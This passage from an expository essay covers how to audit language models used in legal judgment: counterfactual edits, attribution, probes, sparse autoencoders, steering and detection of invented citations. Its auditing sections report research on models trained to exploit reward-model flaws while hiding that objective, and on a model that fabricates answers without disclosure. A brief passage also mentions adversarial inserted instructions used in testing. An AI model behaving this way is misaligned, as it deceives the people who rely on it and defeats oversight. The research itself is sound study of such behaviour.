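The labels are also open to dispute. Fifteen of the 16 annotators called "death" forbidden when judging Andy, and 13 said the same of "hit", while three marked "hit" as relevant. But Andy and Bob had deceived Charlie together and then both attacked him. In many legal systems, a court would have to ask whether they acted jointly, in which case Andy might share responsibility for the death. A judge who considered this and rejected it would have used the "forbidden" facts properly. Chen and colleagues chose simple cases to avoid such disputes, but even in a simple case, a judge may have to consider a fact before setting it aside.

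The study provides less evidence about how models reason at length. Chen and colleagues found that most of the weight belonged to small sets of phrases, and took this as a challenge to the idea that language models can reason in long chains. However, their prompt for criminal cases asked for the charge in one word and ended with "The specific charge is", so none of the models could write out their reasoning, including the version of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to do so. The researchers also shortened the cases and added distracting words about emotions or jobs to some of them, to see whether the models would use those words. The high share of unreliable effects is a concern for small models that answer immediately, but might not apply to a current commercial model that reasons for several minutes over a full file.

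### Longer files and gradient attribution

Each additional phrase doubles the number of versions, so 20 phrases would require more than a million runs, and testing every version of a real case file is impractical. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that assumes few combinations matter and uses a signal-processing technique to find them from a much smaller sample of versions. The method can handle about 1,000 parts of an input and has been applied to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports that SPEX still takes tens of thousands of runs and presents a version that needs fewer. It exploits a common pattern: when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too.

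*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that people struggle to make sense of complex combinations of phrases, and that the human annotations used to check SPEX were plain lists of important words. Such a list can show that "agreement" and "password" matter, but not that they matter only together.

Gradient attribution is an earlier and much cheaper approach. One popular form, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each token, and it adds up the results:

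attribution of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂xᵢ dα, evaluated at b + α(x − b)

Here x is the real input, b is the blank one, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path between them. If a and d represent how fully "axe" and "death" are present, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score in the two-phrase example is 1.0a + 0.5d − 0.3ad. The attribution of "axe" is then the integral of 1.0 − 0.3α, which is 0.85, and that of "death" is 0.35. These equal the SHAP values in this example, and they also don't show the overlap between the two phrases.

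*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) applied integrated gradients to four models with 110 million parameters each, which is very small by current standards. The models had to recognise sentences that overrule earlier law and pick the right holdings in the CaseHOLD collection. Most of the differences between the models came from how they split text into tokens. One model split the surname "Gaskill" into "gas" and "kill", so a lawyer would learn little from an attribution score for either half.

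The signs of the scores were also hard to interpret. On the holdings task, tokens tended to get negative scores in correctly answered examples and positive scores in wrongly answered ones. The average total score was −3.53 for the general model and −0.05 for one of the legal models, although their accuracy was fairly similar (62% and 66%). An expert witness who presented such scores as the weight a model gave to each word would have to explain these patterns.

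### Editing the facts of a case

Counterfactual editing avoids most of these problems by keeping the text readable. It changes a fact and keeps the law the same, the reverse of the authority swap. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes a procedure for testing judicial fairness this way. The tester finds the "trigger sentences" that mention a fact, such as the defendant's sex, replaces the fact with each alternative, and sends every version to the model as a separate query so that the model cannot compare them.

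A fair test also needs edits that *should* change the answer, since a model that always outputs "liable" would never react to an irrelevant fact. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, a separate group from the one behind the masking study, therefore define two measures:

- Invariance is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same after an irrelevant edit, such as a paraphrase or a different level of education.
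- Alignment is the share in which the answer changes after a material edit, for instance from intentional to negligent conduct.

On criminal cases, GPT-5.2 had an alignment score of 0.74. A change from one wrong answer to another would also raise this score, so the researchers separately scored whether the model chose the right statutes after the edit, and that score was 0.69. Invariance was only 0.06, but this was measured using deliberate attacks, such as inserting irrelevant expert opinions or instructions to reach a particular verdict, so it shows little about how the model would react to an ordinary irrelevant detail.

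The largest set of material edits is in *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which contains 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. A language model helped write the edits, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample. The researchers acknowledge that the process may still have left traces in the text that are unrelated to law.

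An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on some of the pairs apparently learned to recognise those traces rather than judge whether the facts supported a charge. It achieved an F1 score of 98.9% on new pairs. The researchers then gave it 200 cases from another collection, each in four versions. Two versions contained enough facts to support the charge, one left out a decisive fact, and one contained only the accusation. The trained model found the charge established in 96.5% of the versions without sufficient support, compared with 63.0% before training.

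So a vendor who reports excellent results on edited cases should also have to show results on edits that someone else wrote using a different method. The salesman's lawyer is in a better position because only the file in dispute matters, and the lawyer can edit its facts one at a time or several at once. These tests need only access to the same version of the product, and a judge can read every edited file. The lawyer can use them to establish that the word "stole" changed the answer, but not how the model interpreted the word.

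## Finding legal concepts in a model's activations

Editing the company's brief doesn't show whether the model represented the fact that the salesman had signed an agreement, or that his employer had kept the customer list secret. To find out, an auditor has to write a list of legal concepts first and then look for those concepts in the activations.

### The CATO factors

Trade-secret law already has such a list. CATO, a program from the 1990s that taught law students to argue from precedents, describes every case by the legal factors it contains. There are 26 of them, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 missing. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, explains that 13 favour the plaintiff and 13 the defendant, and that CATO largely follows the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Several factors fit the salesman's case:

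| Factor | Meaning | Favours | In the salesman's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4 | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Company | The agreement |
| F6 | The plaintiff took security measures | Company | The password |
| F11 | The information is about customers or suppliers | Salesman | It is a customer list |
| F24 | The information was available from public sources | Salesman | Perhaps, if a trade directory lists the same customers |

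F11 could matter a great deal, so the salesman's lawyer would want to know if the model never represented it. In Bench-Capon's coding of *Leo Silfen v. Cream*, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew that the information was confidential, but the information was about customers (F11) and the defendant won.

The catalogue is a good standard because experts wrote its definitions long before anyone examined a language model, so an auditor can't adjust them to suit the features they find. The definitions are also narrow enough for two lawyers to argue about whether a passage meets them. And they help support a legal conclusion. For example, the password supports the claim that the company tried to keep the list secret, which supports the claim that the list is a trade secret.

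However, the catalogue covers only one area of US law, and only the facts that *should* matter there. It doesn't include the word "stole" or the salesman's sex, so an auditor who uses only this catalogue could find a proper ground for the answer but would miss an improper one.

### Reading the factors from three models

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 factors in three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). Real cases usually contain several factors, so the researchers had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about a single factor. A second model labelled every passage without knowing the intended factor, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any.

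In a blind check of 220 random passages, human labels matched the models' labels on 217. This is good evidence for the labels overall but not for each factor, because the check covered only eight passages per factor. If 10% of a factor's labels were wrong, a sample of eight would still contain no wrong labels 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

The researchers ran the passages through each model, recorded the activations at three layers and averaged them over the tokens of each passage. They then trained a probe for each factor on about half of the passages and tested it on the rest. They also trained classifiers that used only one or five features from a published sparse autoencoder, choosing the features that best separated the training passages.

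They scored everything by AUC, which is the chance that a random passage with the factor gets a higher score than a random passage without it. Suppose three passages describing security measures score 9, 7 and 4, and four other passages score 6, 3, 2 and 1. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The passage with the factor scores higher in all but one (4 against 6), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

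With the full activations, the AUC at the best layer was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. Here are the averages over the 26 factors for the classifiers that used only a few features, at each model's middle layer:

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
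| The best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At the best layer for each factor, single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00. The lowest score, 0.861, was for F14, the use of materials under confidentiality restrictions, in the smallest model. Using five features raised it to 0.970. Zhang and Ashley used the test passages to pick the best layer, which slightly inflates these scores, but scores at the second-best layer were typically only about 0.01 lower.

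The random features are a weak baseline. The dictionaries contain between 16,384 and 65,536 features, and the researchers compared the best of them with a random draw that included features that were never active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the baseline is an autoencoder with some parts left random throughout training. If the best feature from that kind of dictionary also scored 0.95, the score would be weak evidence that training had found the model's own concepts.

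### Words or concepts

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier without a language model, based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words each passage contained. It too separated the passages almost perfectly. The passages are easy to separate by their wording. In three of the four published examples for F19, the absence of security measures, a company keeps its secrets on "a shared drive with no access controls". A probe that had learned that phrase would do as well as one that had learned the legal concept. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that they did not separate the factors from the wording that expresses them.

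It is also unclear how well the probes would work on text that people wrote. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam, using one to ten real examples and more written by a language model. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated messages. In the legal study, passages with and without a given factor came from the same process, so a general machine style would not have distinguished them. But the probes could still have learned how one model phrases each factor, and a judge may phrase it quite differently.

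A better test would use passages with the same security vocabulary but different facts. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures. Another possibility is a passage in which the judge doesn't believe the plaintiff's claim that it used a password. A probe for F6 should score both low, whereas a probe that only detects security vocabulary would score them high.

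Tests on real cases are possible too. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 trade-secret cases that legal experts labelled with CATO's factors. Two things would make them harder than the generated passages:

- **Length.** In a passage of three sentences, the sentence about the password supplies about a third of the average activation. In an opinion of 10,000 words, a sentence of 25 words supplies about 0.25%, so a probe would have to work on shorter stretches of text.
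- **Combinations.** A real case mixes factors, sometimes in ways that the training examples never did. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both probes and sparse autoencoders can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, for instance when the training data pairs the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test pairs the first with the third.

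Zhang and Ashley didn't ask the three models to decide a case and made no interventions, so their results don't show that any factor would contribute to a verdict. A model can also have all the relevant factors and combine them badly. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2025, including GPT-5, the factors of two cases and a chart of how the factors support legal issues. They asked the models to list every difference between the cases significant enough to justify a different outcome. Between 11% and 34% of the lists were exactly right, depending on the model.

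### One feature for two factors

F16 applies if someone *could* discover the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering), and F25 applies if the defendant actually *did*. A similar distinction applies to the salesman's customer list. If he could have compiled it from a trade directory, that weakens the claim that the list was a secret. If he actually did, he also came by it honestly.

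The difference can decide a case. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987) was about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it, but the court held that this was only one piece of evidence to weigh, and the plaintiff won. In *Kinnear-Weed v. Humble Oil* (1956), the defendant had reverse-engineered the information, and the defendant won. By Bench-Capon's coding, both plaintiffs had taken security measures and both defendants knew that the information was confidential. (He warns that the coding is his own and only for illustration, and there are other differences between the cases.)

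In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best detects both F16 and F25. Zhang and Ashley take this as a sign that one feature responds to both questions about the same activity. The other two models have separate features for F16 and F25, but in both models F24 (the information was publicly available) and F27 (the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum) share a feature.

The AUC scores give little warning of this. Suppose a feature detects reverse engineering perfectly but can't tell possible from actual. To score it on F25, one compares passages about actual reverse engineering with all the others. Passages about merely possible reverse engineering are only about 3.5% of those others, since there are 26 factors plus the passages without any. The feature would rank the remaining 96.5% correctly and get half of the 3.5% right by luck:

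0.965 + 0.5 × 0.035 ≈ 0.98

So a detector that can't make the one distinction that matters could still have an AUC of 0.98. On F16, this failure might not lower its AUC at all, because the researchers excluded any passage that implied F16 from the comparison, presumably including those about actual reverse engineering.

By the same arithmetic, the F25 probe on the full activations, with an AUC of at least 0.998, must have ranked more than nine in ten of the difficult pairs correctly. The activations of Qwen3-1.7B therefore contain something that separates the two factors, even if it is only the difference between "could" and "did". An auditor who relies on the single feature may lose this information. Anyone who wants to use such a feature in a dispute over reverse engineering should test it on exactly these two kinds of passage.

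### Feature splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies two problems that related concepts cause for sparse autoencoders in general. In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. This is mostly harmless as long as the auditor finds all the parts.

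*Feature absorption* is a worse problem, in which a feature appears to track a general concept but is inactive in some cases where the concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature is active instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". The dictionary's separate feature for the word "short" carried the information about the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

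The sparsity penalty causes this. Say that the direction for "security measure" is (1, 0), that whatever is special about passwords has the direction (0, 1), and that a text about a password has the activation (1, 1). Here are two dictionaries that can both copy it exactly:

| Active features and strengths | Sum of strengths | Is the "security measure" feature active? |
|---|---|---|
| security measure (1, 0) at 1, password (0, 1) at 1 | 2 | Yes |
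| password (0.71, 0.71) at 1.41 | 1.41 | No |

Training favours the second dictionary because its feature strengths add up to less. Its "security measure" feature would still be active for locks and guards, so an auditor who tried a few examples would have no reason to doubt it. But in the salesman's case, where the security measure was a password, the feature would be inactive, and the auditor might report that the model had failed to account for the company's precautions.

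Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. Absorption occurs when one concept implies another, as "password" implies "security measure". Legal catalogues contain many such pairs. For example, F25 (someone has reverse-engineered the product) implies F16 (the product can be reverse-engineered).

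The general and the specific concept can also merge into one feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a dictionary saves by doing this. Let k be the number of related concepts present at once, α the size of what distinguishes each one from the rest, and λ a fixed penalty for every active feature. Separate features copy the activation exactly and cost λk. A shared feature costs only λ but loses the distinguishing parts, which adds an error of α²k. Sharing is therefore cheaper if

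λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Under this formula, two concepts share a feature when the penalty λ exceeds 2α², where α is the size of the parts that distinguish them. If α is 1, the penalty has to exceed 2, but if α is 0.2, it only has to exceed 0.08. Nearly identical concepts are therefore the most likely to share a feature, and lawyers often argue about the differences between such concepts. This may be what happened to F16 and F25 in Qwen3-1.7B, although the evidence for the formula comes from artificial data and, less directly, from word families such as kinds of fruit in a small model.

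### Sparse features or simple probes

An auditor who already has a list of concepts and labelled examples can train an ordinary probe on the full activations instead of using a sparse autoencoder. In the legal study, the probes on full activations scored higher. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers built on sparse features beat the best ordinary method on 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers had expected sparse features to help when examples were few, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, but on average they helped in none of these conditions.

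How often classifiers with sparse features outperform ordinary probes depends on which tokens each can use. The classifiers with sparse features did better 19.6% of the time when they could use every token of a text and the ordinary probes could use only the last one. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

A feature that detects a phrase in English can miss it in another language, which would matter in court. One feature identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. An auditor in Quebec who had tested a "confidentiality agreement" feature only on English contracts could therefore miss the same clause in French ones.

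Research from 2026 also mostly supports using probes over sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the right answers are known. Simple probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that beats earlier autoencoders on one benchmark but is only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models the most important features do not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, a problem that a probe for a fixed label avoids.

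The best argument for sparse features is that they can reveal something nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature which seemed to distinguish AI-written from human text was mostly active on punctuation. This led them to discover a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, another feature often conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the single feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe. The researchers found both problems using sparse features, though they point out that they could have found them with ordinary probes.

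That suggests using two methods in the salesman's case. The auditor should train probes on examples labelled by lawyers to check whether the model registered the agreement, the password or F11. The auditor could look for an influence that isn't in any catalogue, such as the word "stole", by examining the features that are unusually active on the company's brief and then testing the suspicious ones by other means.

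### A good AUC with many false alarms

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks texts. To use the detector, someone has to choose a threshold score above which a text counts as containing the factor. The number of mistakes depends on the threshold and on how common the factor is.

Suppose a law firm searches 10,000 documents for evidence of reverse engineering, and 2% of them contain it. The detector finds 95% of the documents that do (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. It will correctly flag 190 of the 200 relevant documents, but it will also flag 490 of the other 9,800. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, or 28%, are right. The same detector looks much better where the factor is common:

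| Documents with the factor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

This detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, would have an AUC of 0.99 if the scores of both groups of documents followed bell curves of equal width. That is higher than the averages for one or five features in the legal study. Single features achieved an AUC of about 0.95. At that level, a threshold that balances the two kinds of error gives 88% sensitivity and a 12% false alarm rate. For a factor found in 2% of documents, only about 13% of the alarms would then be right.

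The AUC can't reflect any of this because it doesn't depend on how common the factor is. Zhang and Ashley chose it for that reason, since each of their tests had many more passages without the factor than with it. They recommend that later studies also report errors at fixed thresholds. Tyagi and Heimersheim did so for their spam probes by measuring the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Doubling the number of examples by adding generated ones raised the AUC by only 0.026, but it raised the share of spam caught by about 10 percentage points.

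In the salesman's case, the right row of the table depends on which factor the detector is looking for. Security measures (F6) are common in trade-secret litigation and appear in 9 of the 17 real cases that Bench-Capon coded, so a detector with these error rates would probably be right if it reported that the model had registered F6 in the file. A rare factor calls for a stricter threshold. In the law firm's example, with the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 1% of irrelevant documents would make 63% of the alarms correct, but the detector would miss 34 of the 200 relevant documents instead of 10.

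## Testing whether internal features cause legal answers

A probe can show that a model's activations encode a salesman's confidentiality agreement, but not that the answer "liable" depended on it, since the same activations probably also encode the hearing date and the judge's name. Testing that dependence requires intervening on the activations to see whether the answer changes.

A convincing label for a feature is no substitute for testing whether the feature causes the model's answer. Researchers often test a label by checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can pass that test even if it only describes something correlated with what the feature does.

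### Ablation, patching and steering

Let h be the activation at one layer and token, d the direction of a feature (scaled to length 1), and s the strength of the feature there.

**Ablation** replaces the strength with a neutral value s₀:

h′ = h − (s − s₀) × d

The neutral value can be zero or the feature's average strength in similar files. The average is often better, because zeroing a feature that is active in nearly every trade-secret case may put the model in an unusual state. If ablation makes "liable" much less probable, the answer depended on the feature. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have encoded the same fact in another feature or at another token.

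**Patching** takes the replacement from a different run of the model. Suppose the score for "liable" (the log-odds used in the masking study) is 2.0 for the salesman's file and −1.0 for the same file without the agreement. A researcher runs the file without the agreement, inserts one activation from the original run, and gets a score of 1.4. The share of the effect restored is

(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%

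That one activation is therefore enough to restore most of the effect, given the rest of the edited file. Inserting an activation from the edited file into the original run tests the opposite, whether the answer needed it. A whole activation may carry other differences between the two files, so a stricter version changes only the strength along d:

h′ = h(without) + (s(with) − s(without)) × d

**Steering** adds the direction at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

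h′ = h + α × d

If adding a direction to the model's activations raises the probability of "liable", the direction is sufficient to move the answer. This doesn't show that the direction is necessary, because the model might not have used it on the actual file.

### Controls

Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations can change its answer, so an intervention shows little without comparisons. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) provides a good example of such comparisons, although its "judges" are language models that grade other models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored answers an average of 1.56 points lower on a ten-point scale when they included an irrelevant remark, such as that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The researchers calculated a direction from the change these remarks caused in the model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations for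 ordinary answers lowered their scores, and subtracting it for answers with the remark brought their scores back to nearly normal.

Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with random directions of the same length, which had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions for other biases had less than half the effect of the matching direction but several times that of a random one, so the biases are related but not interchangeable. In the salesman example, the equivalent test would compare the agreement feature with both the password feature and random directions. They also required at least 93% of the steered outputs to be valid scores, which rules out the explanation that steering had simply broken the model.

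They claim only that the direction is sufficient to bias the scores. They used the strongest steering that kept the outputs valid and roughly preserved the ranking of the answers, and it moved the scores more than rewriting the text did. The steering was therefore probably stronger than any effect a real remark would have. An auditor can avoid this problem by first recording the feature's strength on a thousand ordinary case files. If it never exceeds 4, an effect that appears only at 40 is irrelevant to the salesman's case. The auditor should also steer the model on unrelated prompts to check that it can still answer simple questions, such as what the capital of France is.

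### Steering moral sentences

The nearest test in research on AI and law is in Liga and Yu's *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (2025). They used 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". Many pairs were paraphrases of one another. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two sentences' activations at the last token, scaled it, and added it at ten layers of Llama-3-8B. They then measured how far this shifted the model's balance between words like "acceptable" and words like "wrong".

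To decide which shifts were large enough to count, they steered the model on neutral prompts about topics such as the weather. On these, 95% of the shifts were smaller than 0.078, so they counted a larger shift in the expected direction as a success:

| Strength α | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 20.1% |

The best result, 57 of 284 pairs, is weaker than it looks. Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the best strength using the same pairs on which they reported its result. They also set the threshold using strengths of at most 1.0, and higher strengths would presumably have shifted the neutral prompts more too. At strengths up to 1.0, the success rate never exceeded 3.5%, while 5% of the shifts on neutral prompts exceed the threshold by definition. The threshold is also low. A shift of 0.078 would raise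 the probability of one of two equally likely words from 50% to about 52%.

Changing only the five most relevant neurons in each of two late layers worked on every pair, and reversing the change reversed the effect. But this test's threshold was half as high, and the procedure flipped the sign of any neuron that at first pushed the answer the wrong way. Randomly chosen neurons would also tend to push the right way after this correction. Liga and Yu left tests with random directions for later work, so nobody knows how much better their chosen neurons are than random ones.

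Steering did not change the text generated from the neutral prompts in any of the 852 comparisons. This is a lenient test, because a probability shift of a few percentage points would rarely replace a highly probable word such as "Paris".

Even a flawless result would apply only to completing moral sentences, not to legal judgment. The prompts contain no evidence, statute or opposing argument. A model could correctly treat lying to save a life as morally acceptable and also conclude that a witness who told such a lie under oath had committed perjury.

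### Detecting invented authorities

Detecting invented authorities is the most promising use of internal tests in law, because anyone can check a warning by looking up the cited authority. In 2025, Anthropic described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could explain some inventions. By default, a group of features leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default. To test this, the researchers activated these features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess. Inventions can also occur without such intervention, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has no other information about it.

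Researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Steering along them made the model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The mechanism might apply to case names, which often consist of familiar parts. For example, one of the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", includes the name of a real airline. However, a test on basketball players doesn't show that the mechanism applies to citations.

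Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed texts, and used Claude with web search to label each entity as supported or not. The probe gives each token a score, and an entity's score is that of its highest-scoring token. Here are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on long texts about general topics:

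| Method | AUC | Invented entities caught at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (comparing the meanings of repeated answers) | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small changes to the model itself | 0.90 | 72% |

The labels behind these scores are imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

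At the invention rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, about 66 of every 1,000 citations a law firm checked would be invented. If the best probe worked as well on citations as on general topics, it would catch 48 of them, miss 18, and flag 93 real citations by mistake. A probe with that many errors would be more useful inside a product, where it could trigger a search before the user sees the text. Obeso and colleagues tried the simpler approach of stopping the answer whenever the probe's score got too high. When this meaningfully reduced the number of inventions, about half of the correct answers were lost too, and they consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes use.

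Their prompts included some about landmark court cases, and in one example the probe flagged the made-up detail "at his residence in San Diego". But the main results include no separate score for law. The probes also target entities, and a false description of a real case may not contain any invented ones. They are therefore best suited to detecting invented cases, which are already the easiest citation errors to check.

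A probe trained on one model also worked on text from other models, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A firm could therefore run a commercial product's answer through an open model instead of asking the supplier for activations. The result would show whether the open model's activations resemble those for invented entities, but it would not be evidence of how the commercial product arrived at the citation. A small model may also flag a real but obscure case as invented because the model doesn't know the case.

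Researchers have also used a natural-language autoencoder to look for signs of invention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool. One model turns an activation into a short English description, a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match to the original activation.

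For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as retrieving a citation, that were impossible because information was missing. They kept the tasks in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented an answer without disclosing it. Descriptions of the activations at the invented text sometimes included phrases like "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts suggested an invention. Such a test could distinguish a legal product that misremembers a case from one that covers up a failed search. However, the results varied so much between training runs of the same tool that they did not use them to compare designs.

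### Whether internal access helps an auditor

Researchers use auditing games to test whether internal tools help auditors who, unlike those checking for invented citations, don't know what problem to look for. One group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit most of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

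This doesn't show that examining the internals made the difference, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes in this game relied heavily on such data, so they had AI agents audit the model without it. The salesman's lawyer would almost certainly not get that data either. Agents with the new tool found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

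Even with the best available tool, an auditor would miss the planted objective more than five times in six. Ten independent audits with a 13% success rate would all fail about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), so a vendor could not clear its product by showing that an audit found nothing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. Tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the audited model were the most effective, ahead of tools that examined its internals. Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so it is hard to predict how well any tool would work on a bias that nobody planted.

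Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that had arisen naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such edits and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which ones had changed a model's behaviour and which had not. Its predictions were no better with access to sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations than with the transcript alone. The result was the same for models from two other companies.

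Karvonen and colleagues explain that planted behaviours are easier to find because they often show up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, like a secret word. A natural cause is usually part of the prompt, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising. The tools nearly always picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but their English descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. On the salesman's file, such a tool would probably report an accusation of theft and a finding of liability, and the auditor would still have to guess whether the accusation led to the finding.

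The study allowed tools only to read activations, because intervening on them would have been close to running the experiment whose result the model had to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against ablation or patching. They do show that if the lawyer suspects the word "stole" is affecting the answer, replacing the word is a better test than any amount of reading activations. Fully investigating one behaviour by editing prompts cost only $1 to $2.

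### What English descriptions add

A description of an activation is much easier to read than a list of numbered features, but its errors can be hard to notice. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model picked the true description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one, two or four claims replaced by plausibly worded false ones, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time. A description could therefore clearly match the salesman's file but wrongly state that he had signed a non-compete clause. Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details.

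Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on broad themes in the descriptions of activations and on claims that recur at several tokens. They also show how to intervene by editing a description, converting both versions back into activations, and steering with the difference. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's activations halfway through a rhyme, Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. A lawyer could similarly replace "signed an agreement" with "signed nothing", and the court could at least read the edit.

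The descriptions may also reveal an influence that the file never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The model identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves. An auditor might similarly discover that a model represented a witness as a foreigner even though nothing in the file said so. Ablation could then test whether this affected the verdict.

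### An experiment on a party's occupation

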